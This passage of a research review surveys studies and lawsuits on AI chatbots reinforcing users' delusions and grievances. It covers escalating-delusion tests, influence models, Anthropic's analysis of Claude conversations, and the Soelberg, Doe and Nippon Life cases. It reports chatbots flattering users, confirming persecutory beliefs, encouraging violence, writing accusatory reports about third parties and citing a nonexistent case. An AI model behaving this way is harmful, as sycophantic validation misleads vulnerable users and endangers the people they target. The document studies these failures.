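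Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested how actual systems change. In late 2025, they sent 15 models the same 30 messages from an invented user, one for each simulated day. The user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moved from odd experiences and suspicious questions about technology to psychotic ideas. Four raters judged whether each reply took the user's ideas at face value or recognised a mental health problem.

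Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the problem on day 3 and immediately advised the user to stop talking to it. GPT-4o did not recognise it until day 22 and did not advise the user to cut back or stop until day 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 took the ideas at face value for all 30 days. They became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse, which might have made them more persuasive to a real person.

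Most of these models are at least a year old, and the researchers ran only one conversation with each. The messages were fixed in advance, so the study can't show how the replies would have affected the user. Still, the differences are large enough that using a single value of π for all assistants, or for every stage of a conversation, would be misleading. The task was also easier than recognising an escalating grievance. The invented user was plainly unwell by the final week, whereas the employee's thirtieth message might be a well-organised request for help with a formal complaint.

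### Four paths of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had delusions, mostly recruited through a support group for those who feel that chatbots harmed them. An automated classifier labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then modelled how earlier messages affect later ones along four paths: from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the chatbot, from the user's own earlier messages, and from the chatbot's own earlier messages. For a user's message, the model is

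log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁ × recent chatbot endorsements + β₂ × user's own recent endorsements

The equation for the chatbot's messages has the same form. Each endorsement adds to a running total that decays with every turn, so endorsements close together can accumulate. The coefficient β scales the effect, and the half-life is the number of turns it takes for half the effect to fade, counting only the turns of the party being influenced.

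| Path | Coefficient (β) | Half-life (turns) | Odds at the next message multiplied by | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| User's own messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's own messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |

The coefficients alone exaggerate the user's effect on the chatbot, because most of that effect fades before the chatbot's next message. The fourth column accounts for this fading and gives the effect of a single endorsement on the odds of another in the next message. For a typical user with no recent endorsements on either side, a delusional reply from the chatbot would raise the chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion from about 5% to 8%. A delusional message from the user would raise the chatbot's chance from about 7% to 21%.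 But the chatbot's influence lasts longer, and by the third turn it is stronger than the user's.

Mehta and colleagues compared this model with a one-way version in which the chatbot echoes the user but doesn't influence them. The two-way model fitted the logs much better (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). This shows that the link exists in the data but not that it is strong, because with so many messages even a slight influence would be statistically significant. The accumulated influence in the table is a better guide to its strength. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 1.5, roughly as much as the user's own earlier endorsements did.

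The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven. This makes sense because the earlier messages stay in the context window. If an assistant writes on Monday that an employee's manager is retaliating, it can build on that sentence in the same chat on Tuesday, whatever the employee says. Models of sycophancy based only on the user's latest message, such as Chandra and colleagues', leave this out.

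The chatbot's influence on itself also complicates the comparison with *folie à deux*, because a user may introduce a belief and later begin to doubt it while the chatbot keeps repeating it based on its own earlier messages. In the model, all influence resets to zero at the start of each conversation, so the model can't show whether stored memory would carry the belief into a new chat.

### Why sequence does not prove cause

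Mehta and colleagues use Granger causality, a weaker notion than cause. One series of events Granger-causes another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second over those based on the second's own past alone. Since causes come before their effects, we should find this pattern if the chatbots were influencing the users, but we could also find it without any such influence.

Suppose a man writes that he has seen the same van outside his house three times this week. The classifier doesn't count this as a delusion. The chatbot replies that somebody may be monitoring him, which does count, and in his next message he says that the police are watching him. In the data, the delusion appears first in the chatbot's reply. But he may have believed it before he typed anything, and the chatbot may only have put his hint into words. Lack of sleep could have a similar effect, making his messages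 stranger through the night and giving the chatbot more to echo.

The labelling could also create part of the link. The classifier read the three preceding messages along with the one it was labelling, so an openly delusional reply from the chatbot might lead it to label an ambiguous user message as delusional too. Its labels matched human judgement only moderately well. Most human raters would not have flagged about a third of the user messages that it flagged.

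Randomly assigning people to chatbots that do or don't endorse their delusions could settle the matter, but Mehta and colleagues rightly consider such an experiment unethical. Their results match what a feedback loop would produce and make the pure echo theory less likely. But the results come from 19 people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, and the delusions were mostly about conscious AI and grand scientific theories. An influence that helps sustain such delusions might be weaker or stronger for a belief about a former employer.

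### Suspicion in simulated conversations

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to persecution because it tracks different kinds of delusional language separately. The researchers built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. One group of people had posted at least 100 times in forums about paranoia, hallucinations, feelings of unreality and similar experiences. The comparison group had posted about subjects such as cooking and physics. A small language model imitated each person from five of their posts and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. A classifier then scored each of the simulated user's messages from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

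The score rose by about 0.02 per turn for the first group with all three models, and fell slightly for the comparison group. The researchers also sorted the language into 11 themes. The theme nearest to a persecutory grievance is perceived surveillance and targeting, which covers words such as "watched", "silenced" and "banned".

| Theme | GPT-5 | Llama-8B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting that reality is real | +0.0130 | +0.0157 | +0.0187 |
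| Surveillance and targeting | +0.0095 | +0.0128 | +0.0114 |
| Grandiosity | +0.0090 | +0.0094 | +0.0127 |
| Feeling detached from the world | +0.0101 | +0.0043 | +0.0043 |

These figures are changes in score per turn for the first group. Shimgekar and colleagues argue that conversation amplifies themes in which people explain or interpret events, including the appraisal of threats, more than themes in which they describe an experience. That holds on average, but with GPT-5, feelings of detachment rose slightly faster than suspicion. Suspicion ranks fourth of the 11 themes on average, just ahead of grandiosity, which doesn't support the idea that chatbots encourage grandiose beliefs much more than persecutory ones. That idea was one possible explanation for why most published clinical cases involve grandiose beliefs.

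This evidence is limited because both sides of the conversation were language models, and the simulated user was instructed to write like someone who posts about these experiences. The classifier learned to identify delusion-related language from the forum each post came from, so a simulated user could have scored higher merely by returning to its usual subject. When the researchers did not match the two groups on writing style and activity, the rise disappeared for GPT-5 and shrank to 0.004 for Qwen. Even a reliable rise would be a change in language, not necessarily in anyone's conviction.

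One of the paper's examples resembles an ordinary grievance against an institution. The user writes that a website's moderators are secretly discussing him and that they changed the site just after he posted. The AI replies that this sounds alarming, adds that moderators do sometimes monitor accounts without explanation, and asks whether he has noticed "other patterns that suggest they are watching you". The remark about moderators is true, but the question prompts him to look only for more evidence that supports his suspicion. He then selects the evidence himself, whereas the bot selects it in Chandra and colleagues' model.

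In a further test, the researchers put the user's current score into the AI's instructions at every turn. Given the same complaint about moderators, the AI now said it could not confirm their intentions and offered to explain how moderation works or how to appeal. Across the simulations, scores fell by nearly 0.02 per turn instead of rising. This test gives better evidence that the AI's replies matter than the comparison between the two groups does, because the simulated users were the same and only the AI's instructions differed. But a language model playing a suspicious person may follow a calmer reply much more readily than a real suspicious person would.

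## Persecution stories in real conversations and court cases

Real users also bring such suspicions to assistants, though only in a small share of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's models did nearly all the reading.

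Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three risks. A conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with Claude's, or leave Claude to make decisions that depend on the user's values. Afterwards, software grouped descriptions of similar conversations into clusters, and a model summarized each cluster. Quoted phrases in those summaries are illustrations, not anyone's exact words.

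For beliefs about reality, a moderate grade meant Claude had supported a questionable belief or let a misperception stand. A severe grade meant it had confirmed a delusional belief, such as one about a government plot, or supplied made-up information. Opus gave the severe grade to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases.

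This figure is rough. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of Opus's grades came within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a grade of moderate would pass that check even if a person called the conversation severe. The figure is also a rate per conversation, so one person with a consuming suspicion could account for dozens of conversations. And the first step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so someone openly planning revenge on a former employer might not appear in the results.

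### How the beliefs grew

About 7,200 conversations were graded moderate or severe for distortion of beliefs about reality, and they formed 132 clusters. Claude contributed most often through sycophantic validation, and next most often through false precision, giving specific answers about things nobody could know. Fabrication was rare, so a company that checked replies only for invented facts would miss most of these conversations.

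The commonest subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Many grievances turn on exactly this, as the insurance employee's does.

In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and they rarely tested their beliefs against anything else. This resembles the loop that Chandra and colleagues modelled, but the evidence is indirect because a model coded summaries of clusters rather than individual conversations. A conversation therefore counts as escalating if it belongs to a cluster whose summary describes escalation.

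### Persecution and disputes

In one severe cluster of conversations about personal persecution, users moved over 30 to 50 or more exchanges from a first suspicion to accounts of organised stalking or surveillance by relatives, colleagues, intelligence services or criminal networks. They offered everyday events as evidence, such as technical glitches, social media activity or coincidences of timing. Claude answered with phrases like "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". Users kept asking "am I crazy?" and treated each answer as further proof. Claude seldom questioned whether the story was plausible or suggested seeing a professional.

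"Am I crazy?" is hard to answer safely when a user asks it about a stalking network. A frightened person may need to hear "no," but will probably take it to mean that the network exists. An assistant would have to acknowledge the fear and say separately that a glitch and a coincidence don't establish who, if anyone, is behind them.

Some of these users may have been partly right. People do stalk former partners, and a victim's evidence can be small events that look ordinary to a stranger. Opus had only the transcripts, so it couldn't rule out that someone was following the user.

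Another severe cluster, which Sharma and colleagues place under moral judgement, is closer to querulous behaviour. It includes legal disputes, conflicts at work, and quarrels with neighbours, institutions and business opponents. Claude judged the other side ("gaslighting", "monsters"), divided blame by percentage, and praised confrontational tactics as a "kill shot" or a "nuclear weapon". Users asked who was right, accepted the answer, and used it to justify increasingly aggressive action. Claude did not ask them what a fair or proportionate response would be.

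In most conversations graded moderate or severe for moral judgement, the level of risk stayed steady throughout. Users seemed to want repeated verdicts on one situation, without developing a more elaborate theory of it. However, a dispute could still escalate even if each conversation about it was steady. A complainant who asks about his neighbour in March and about the judge in September may get the same kind of reply both times, although the dispute has become much worse. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it would not have detected this.

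Two clusters graded moderate are also relevant. In one, Claude called users' colleagues and supervisors "toxic" or "vultures" and told users that their interpretations were "completely right", although some had asked whether they were being too paranoid. Users resigned or refused to work with people partly because of these replies. In the other, Claude called users' spouses abusive after hearing one side. When some users added context or expressed mixed feelings, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising the abuse. That could be right, since victims do sometimes minimise abuse. But it also treats the user's second thoughts as evidence for the accusation, and in a private chat those thoughts may be the only defence anyone offers of the spouse.

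### Possible and observed harm

These grades describe how a conversation could affect someone's beliefs, whether or not it did. To look for actual harm, the researchers had Opus search the moderate and severe conversations for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. It found such signs in roughly 700 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.048%.

In one summary of about 50 of these cases, some users had come to believe in coordinated surveillance by the police or intelligence agencies, and others in vast property or financial frauds. They had written documents, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships. Some had lost money or got into legal trouble. Most still held their beliefs. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably.

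The researchers think 0.048% is probably too low, because people who act on a chatbot's advice rarely return to report what happened. It could also be too high, because a user who tells Claude that "the puzzle pieces are fitting together" may have believed the whole story before opening the chat. The search found no cases in which Claude had distorted a user's moral judgement, but it relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation, so it would miss a man who was still pleased with Claude's verdict on his neighbour.

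### Nineteen chat logs

A week of separate conversations is too short to show what happens to one person over months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses longer records, the same 19 logs to which Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of influence. Some came from users who responded to a survey about unintended harm from chatbots, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred a few users whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so the sample can't indicate how common such cases are.

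After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 53 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, then cut them to 28. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, mental health, and talk of harming oneself or others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied them to 391,562 messages. Where the records identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. In a chart that weights participants equally, the figure is more than 70%. One person's log supplies almost a third of all the messages, which may explain part of the difference. Besides flattery, the category includes restating what the user has said, which any good listener does and which happened in 36% of chatbot messages. More worryingly, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.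 In one log, the user brought articles and the opinions of acquaintances as evidence against a belief, and the chatbot dismissed them. A complainant might present a friend's advice to settle, and a chatbot might dismiss that too.

Two of the researchers manually checked every message that Gemini had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in about 60% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged or assisted it in 33.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which is probably the discouragement figure used by mistake. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and described what might follow as "retribution".

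That user believed a company had wronged him, and he wanted revenge. Otherwise, the logs contain little that resembles a persistent grievance. Three of the 19 users felt someone was watching them. In a fourth log, the chatbot persuaded the user that discovering a suppressed secret had put them in danger. Scientific fantasies and conscious AI were each about three times as common as the feeling of being watched. None of the published case summaries mentions a lawsuit or a dispute with an employer. The study shows that chatbots can keep agreeing with someone through tens of thousands of messages, but it provides only indirect evidence about complainants.

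### How many people are affected

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 560,000 ChatGPT users a week, about 0.07% of all users at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It counted people who seemed unwell, whatever ChatGPT said to them. Anthropic's similar figure of 0.076% measures something different, the share of conversations in which Claude's replies might distort someone's beliefs, whether or not that person was ill.

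Neither figure measures how many users have a consuming grievance. A litigant's requests for help with an appeal could look entirely reasonable. Moore and colleagues also advise caution about any prevalence figure that relies on a language model to classify chats.

The trend over time is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share graded moderate or severe for at least one of the three risks rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

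### The Adams and Soelberg lawsuits

Lawsuits provide detail about individual cases that the surveys lack. But a legal complaint is one party's account, and that party has good reason to select the most damaging exchanges.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said he killed her and then himself in early August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That December, her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court. The complaint describes the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025).

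Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal suit later that month. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the two complaints allege Soelberg spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o over several months. The model allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him, and did not challenge it or trigger any safeguard. The plaintiffs blame the model's sycophancy and ChatGPT's stored memory of earlier conversations. The federal suit also alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

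OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because it overlapped with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that a product could encourage harm to others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, and that OpenAI might have known more about one risk than the other. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

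Soelberg's alleged beliefs were persecutory and had a named target, but the reports don't describe him as pursuing a complaint or demanding a remedy. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit against OpenAI. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then helped her plan his murder.

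### The Doe lawsuit

A third case is closer to the course that Mullen and Lester describe in querulous people. In April 2026 a San Francisco woman, using the name Jane Doe, sued OpenAI over the conduct of a former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who is not a party to the case. The *Complaint* (2026), written by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that after months of heavy use of GPT-4o he became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea, which the chatbot called a "remarkable breakthrough". When nobody in medicine took the invention seriously, the chatbot allegedly told him that he had attracted "powerful forces" and that helicopters near his home were watching him.

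Doe urged him in July 2025 to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had first presented her concern as a misunderstanding, and later as manipulation. It then produced dozens of reports about her, styled as psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and gave her 26%. Another described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". He sent reports like these to her family, friends and business contacts.

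Doe had no access to the chats when she sued. Her lawyers reconstructed them from the reports, from emails he sent or copied to her, and from his own descriptions. One of his emails complicates the complaint's claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". He wrote that ChatGPT had once told him he was "metabolically broken" but now rated him "a level 10 in sanity". He credited the change to "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". If that is accurate, the chatbot disagreed with him at first and came to agree after he kept pressing it. He then cited its approval as proof, much as Mullen and Lester's petitioners cited polite letters from ministers.

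The evidence about what OpenAI was told is stronger, because the complaint quotes emails between the company, the man and Doe. The table is based on the complaint's account.

| Date | What reached OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | An automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity | Closed the account and rejected his appeal the same day |
| 29 August | A further internal review | Restored access and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it |
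| 29–31 August | His emails demanding money and his paid subscription, with a link to a report naming Doe | Treated the matter as a login problem, and later restored the subscription |
| 13 November | Doe's notice that he was stalking her with ChatGPT's help, and her request for a permanent ban | Called her report "extremely serious and troubling" the next day, then sent nothing further |

The man treated the August ban as a false accusation for which OpenAI owed him compensation. He now had a grievance against the company itself, and its apology gave that grievance some support. This resembles Lester's warning that penalties give a querulous litigant something new to fight about. This doesn't mean OpenAI should have left the account open, but banning him and then reversing the ban without explanation may have been worse than either decision alone.

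The complaint alleges that when an employee restored the account in August, it contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows of these titles from a screenshot the man sent her in late September, so the chats may not have existed at the time of the review. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, suggests in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. File names in the complaint support that guess. Nobody has publicly established what the "violence list" was.

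After Doe's notice, the man left her threatening voicemails. On 31 December, according to the complaint, he used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she might be dead, then sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. That finding concerns his ability to take part in his defence, not ChatGPT's influence on him. On 8 April a judge ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

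Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That timing is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless "the situation" meant the alleged stalker's release.

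Doe wants damages and an order that would stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style reports on identifiable people. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. This temporary order does not decide whether the allegations are true. OpenAI objected that barring someone from using ChatGPT for any purpose could violate his right to free speech. Volokh shares this concern, particularly because the man had no chance to speak for himself in the case.

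Kahn also ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. The logs could confirm or refute some of what the lawyers had to infer in the complaint, such as whether the man called Doe an enemy before ChatGPT did, and how ChatGPT replied when he first mentioned her.

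## Chatbots as drafters of lawsuits and complaints

To sue someone, a person has to turn a grievance into documents that a court will accept. This used to take a lawyer or a lot of patience, and many people gave up at that point. ChatGPT can draft a motion in about a minute, even if the motion has no chance of success. An insurance company now blames OpenAI for dozens of court papers that a former claimant allegedly produced with ChatGPT.

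### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The American insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). The complaint is largely about Graciela Dela Torre, who is not a defendant. She was suing Nippon Life at the time, so the complaint is her opponent's account of her, and no court has ruled on most of it.

Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Nippon Life began paying her benefits in 2019 for problems with her hands and elbows, and stopped in November 2021 after deciding she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She hired lawyers, sued, and settled on 2 January 2024, giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

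A year later, on 3 January 2025, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on 7 January that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release, and that nobody could reopen the case. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was gaslighting her by invalidating her feelings, dismissing her perspective and deflecting responsibility, and she then fired her lawyers.

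If ChatGPT did answer like this, it treated a legal question as an emotional one. A lawyer's letter can be curt and still be right about the law. ChatGPT also had the lawyer's own words, which an assistant usually lacks in a quarrel, and could have compared them with the rules on reopening a case. But the exchange is not public, and Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, points out that it is unclear how Nippon Life learned of it.

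On 22 January, Dela Torre filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted it. The motion relied on Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules, which lists the grounds for setting aside a judgment. One of her arguments was that her own lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The motion put this under Rule 60(b)(3), although that provision covers fraud and misconduct by an opposing party. She filed two days before the one-year limit for such motions expired, and she might well have missed the deadline without an assistant.

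The judge denied the motion on 13 February, writing that the plaintiff's "second thoughts" about the settlement were not a valid reason to reopen the case. The day before, the plaintiff had sued two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup, for fraud, breach of fiduciary duty and other claims. On 10 March she added Nippon Life as a defendant. She later accused its in-house lawyer of forgery and asked the court to sanction him.

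### How many papers she filed

Reports of the case give very different numbers of filings. In the first lawsuit, Nippon Life counts 30 after the motion to reopen: 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices or statements. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. One document is on both lists, so the second lawsuit has 57 distinct filings, for 87 across both lawsuits. The true total is a little higher, because this count leaves out the motion to reopen, her complaints, and at least one other paper that Nippon Life quotes but doesn't list.

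*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) mentions only the 30 filings from the first lawsuit. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports more than 60 filings and a subpoena, probably because Kalish added the 21 and 44 motions and left out the other filings. Bayles counts about four dozen filings in the first case alone, more than Nippon Life does.

Nippon Life says ChatGPT helped write all of her papers. It points to their tone and layout, including small scales-of-justice symbols beside the headings, and to a citation for a 2013 decision called *Carr v. Gateway*. No decision by that name exists at that reference, yet when Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave the same reference and a summary. Nippon Life concludes that the case exists only in her papers and in ChatGPT's "mind". Bayles found that this conclusion is overstated. The Supreme Court of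 Illinois did decide a case by that name in 2011 and refused to force the parties into arbitration, but the case was about computers, not disability insurance.

### The claims and the defence

Nippon Life claims that OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, aided an abuse of process (the use of court procedures for a purpose they were not designed for), and practised law without a licence. It wants about $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

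Nippon Life's claim of inducement is hard to reconcile with its own dates. By its account, Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January that she wanted to reopen the case, and turned to ChatGPT only on about 7 January. ChatGPT may have made her surer, or led her to lose the one adviser who disagreed, but it apparently did not give her the idea. Nippon Life's stronger argument is that a person with no legal training and injured hands could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT made her conviction easier to act on, whether or not it strengthened it.

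The complaint also includes several pages on Dela Torre's state of mind, describing her as vengeful and driven by "sustained animosity". Nippon Life has an interest in describing her this way, because it must show an ulterior motive to win its abuse of process claim. It also infers her motive largely from documents that it says ChatGPT wrote, so an angry phrase in them could have come from her or from the software. A person who regrets a settlement and suspects that her lawyer let her down may just be disappointed, and the complaint contains no clinical evidence of anything else.

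OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, it called ChatGPT a helpful research aid and argued that Nippon Life's frustration at defending a lawsuit by someone without a lawyer was "no basis to hold OpenAI liable". OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give legal advice. Nippon Life replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of the chats through its monitoring.

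Nippon Life's case against OpenAI was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish wrote about it. He notes that a 1917 Illinois law against corporations selling legal services would seem to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon Life sued under an older law about unlicensed individuals. So Nippon Life could lose on its third claim without the court deciding whether a chatbot's maker may give legal advice.

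### What the lawyer, the labour and the wait used to do

Lawyers turn down many people because they have a licence and a reputation to protect and lose time on hopeless cases. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". Tripp thinks an AI system tends to make everything look possible, because its data usually includes some situation in which the thing was possible.

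A lawyer may refuse a case because the claim is bad, or because it is good but too small to pay for the lawyer's time. An assistant that helps everyone will help with both kinds of claim. This is useful to someone whose landlord has kept a $900 deposit, but much less so to someone who has already signed away the claim. Dela Torre's lawyer refused because the claim was bad, and the judge agreed with him within weeks.

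Drafting a lawsuit used to take labour. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a case in Minnesota in which a 69-year-old man sued over the same dispute first without AI and then with it. His first complaint, which was handwritten, sought $275,000 from his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge. The court dismissed it within a month because it had no jurisdiction. Three months later he sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. This complaint was typed and came with 50 further filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that supposedly supported him. The court dismissed it too, in a 14-page ruling.

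AI made little difference to the outcome. It doesn't seem to have been the source of his conviction either, since he had already sued once by hand. But it increased the volume of his filings, and may have made it easier for him to believe that his first suit failed because of its presentation. He now plans to use AI to write filings fit for the Supreme Court.

Chatbots may also shorten the wait between getting angry and sending something. On 8 July 2025, the court gave Nippon Life's lawyer extra time because he had been hurt in an accident. According to Nippon Life, Dela Torre filed a motion that same day demanding proof of his injuries. She felt that the court had not shown her own physical limitations the same consideration, which may have been reasonable. Someone who had to draft such a motion alone, with painful hands, might have left it until the next morning and then thought better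 of it, though we can't tell whether she would have.

Finally, legal vocabulary can make a weak claim look strong, especially to the person making it. In an email to an arbitration body, Dela Torre allegedly wrote that the court had granted one of her requests for judicial notice, when it had denied the request. Nippon Life calls the misstatement deliberate. But a person without legal training could easily think a court has accepted a document when it has only filed it, particularly if the document has a formal title and a docket number.

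### More citations, more dismissals

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for this contrast between form and substance in 12,842 complaints by self-represented people in two large categories of federal case, civil rights and "other statutory". He flagged a complaint as probably AI-written if it combined sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also met this test. After subtracting the rate for those earlier complaints, he estimated that AI had visibly shaped about 14% of the later complaints written without a court form.

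| Freely written complaints after ChatGPT's release | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended at the earliest stage, before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The difference in wins is not meaningful, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and about three of them were wins. The higher dismissal rate may arise because an assistant adds citations without improving the underlying claim, or because people whom lawyers have turned away are more likely to use AI and had weaker claims to begin with.

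Timing could also explain part of the gap. AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average than the others. The newest cases have a result only if they ended quickly, which often means they were dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open. He describes the results as associations and distinguishes access to justice from "access to drafting", the ability to produce a complaint that a court will file.

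### A surge in the federal courts

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented party. The share began to climb after 2023 and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

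| | Before AI | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented share of cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Docket entries in a self-represented case's first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in a represented case's first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Almost all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases nearly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a well-organised account of the facts. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases.

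The study's most quoted figure is a 158% rise in docket entries per court. Docket entries are the items on a court's running list of everything that happens in a case. Most of the rise reflects the number of cases, which grew by roughly 87%. Entries per case rose by 38%, and the two increases compound to 158%. Docket entries also include judges' orders and the other side's replies, so self-represented people did not produce all of the 38% increase. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

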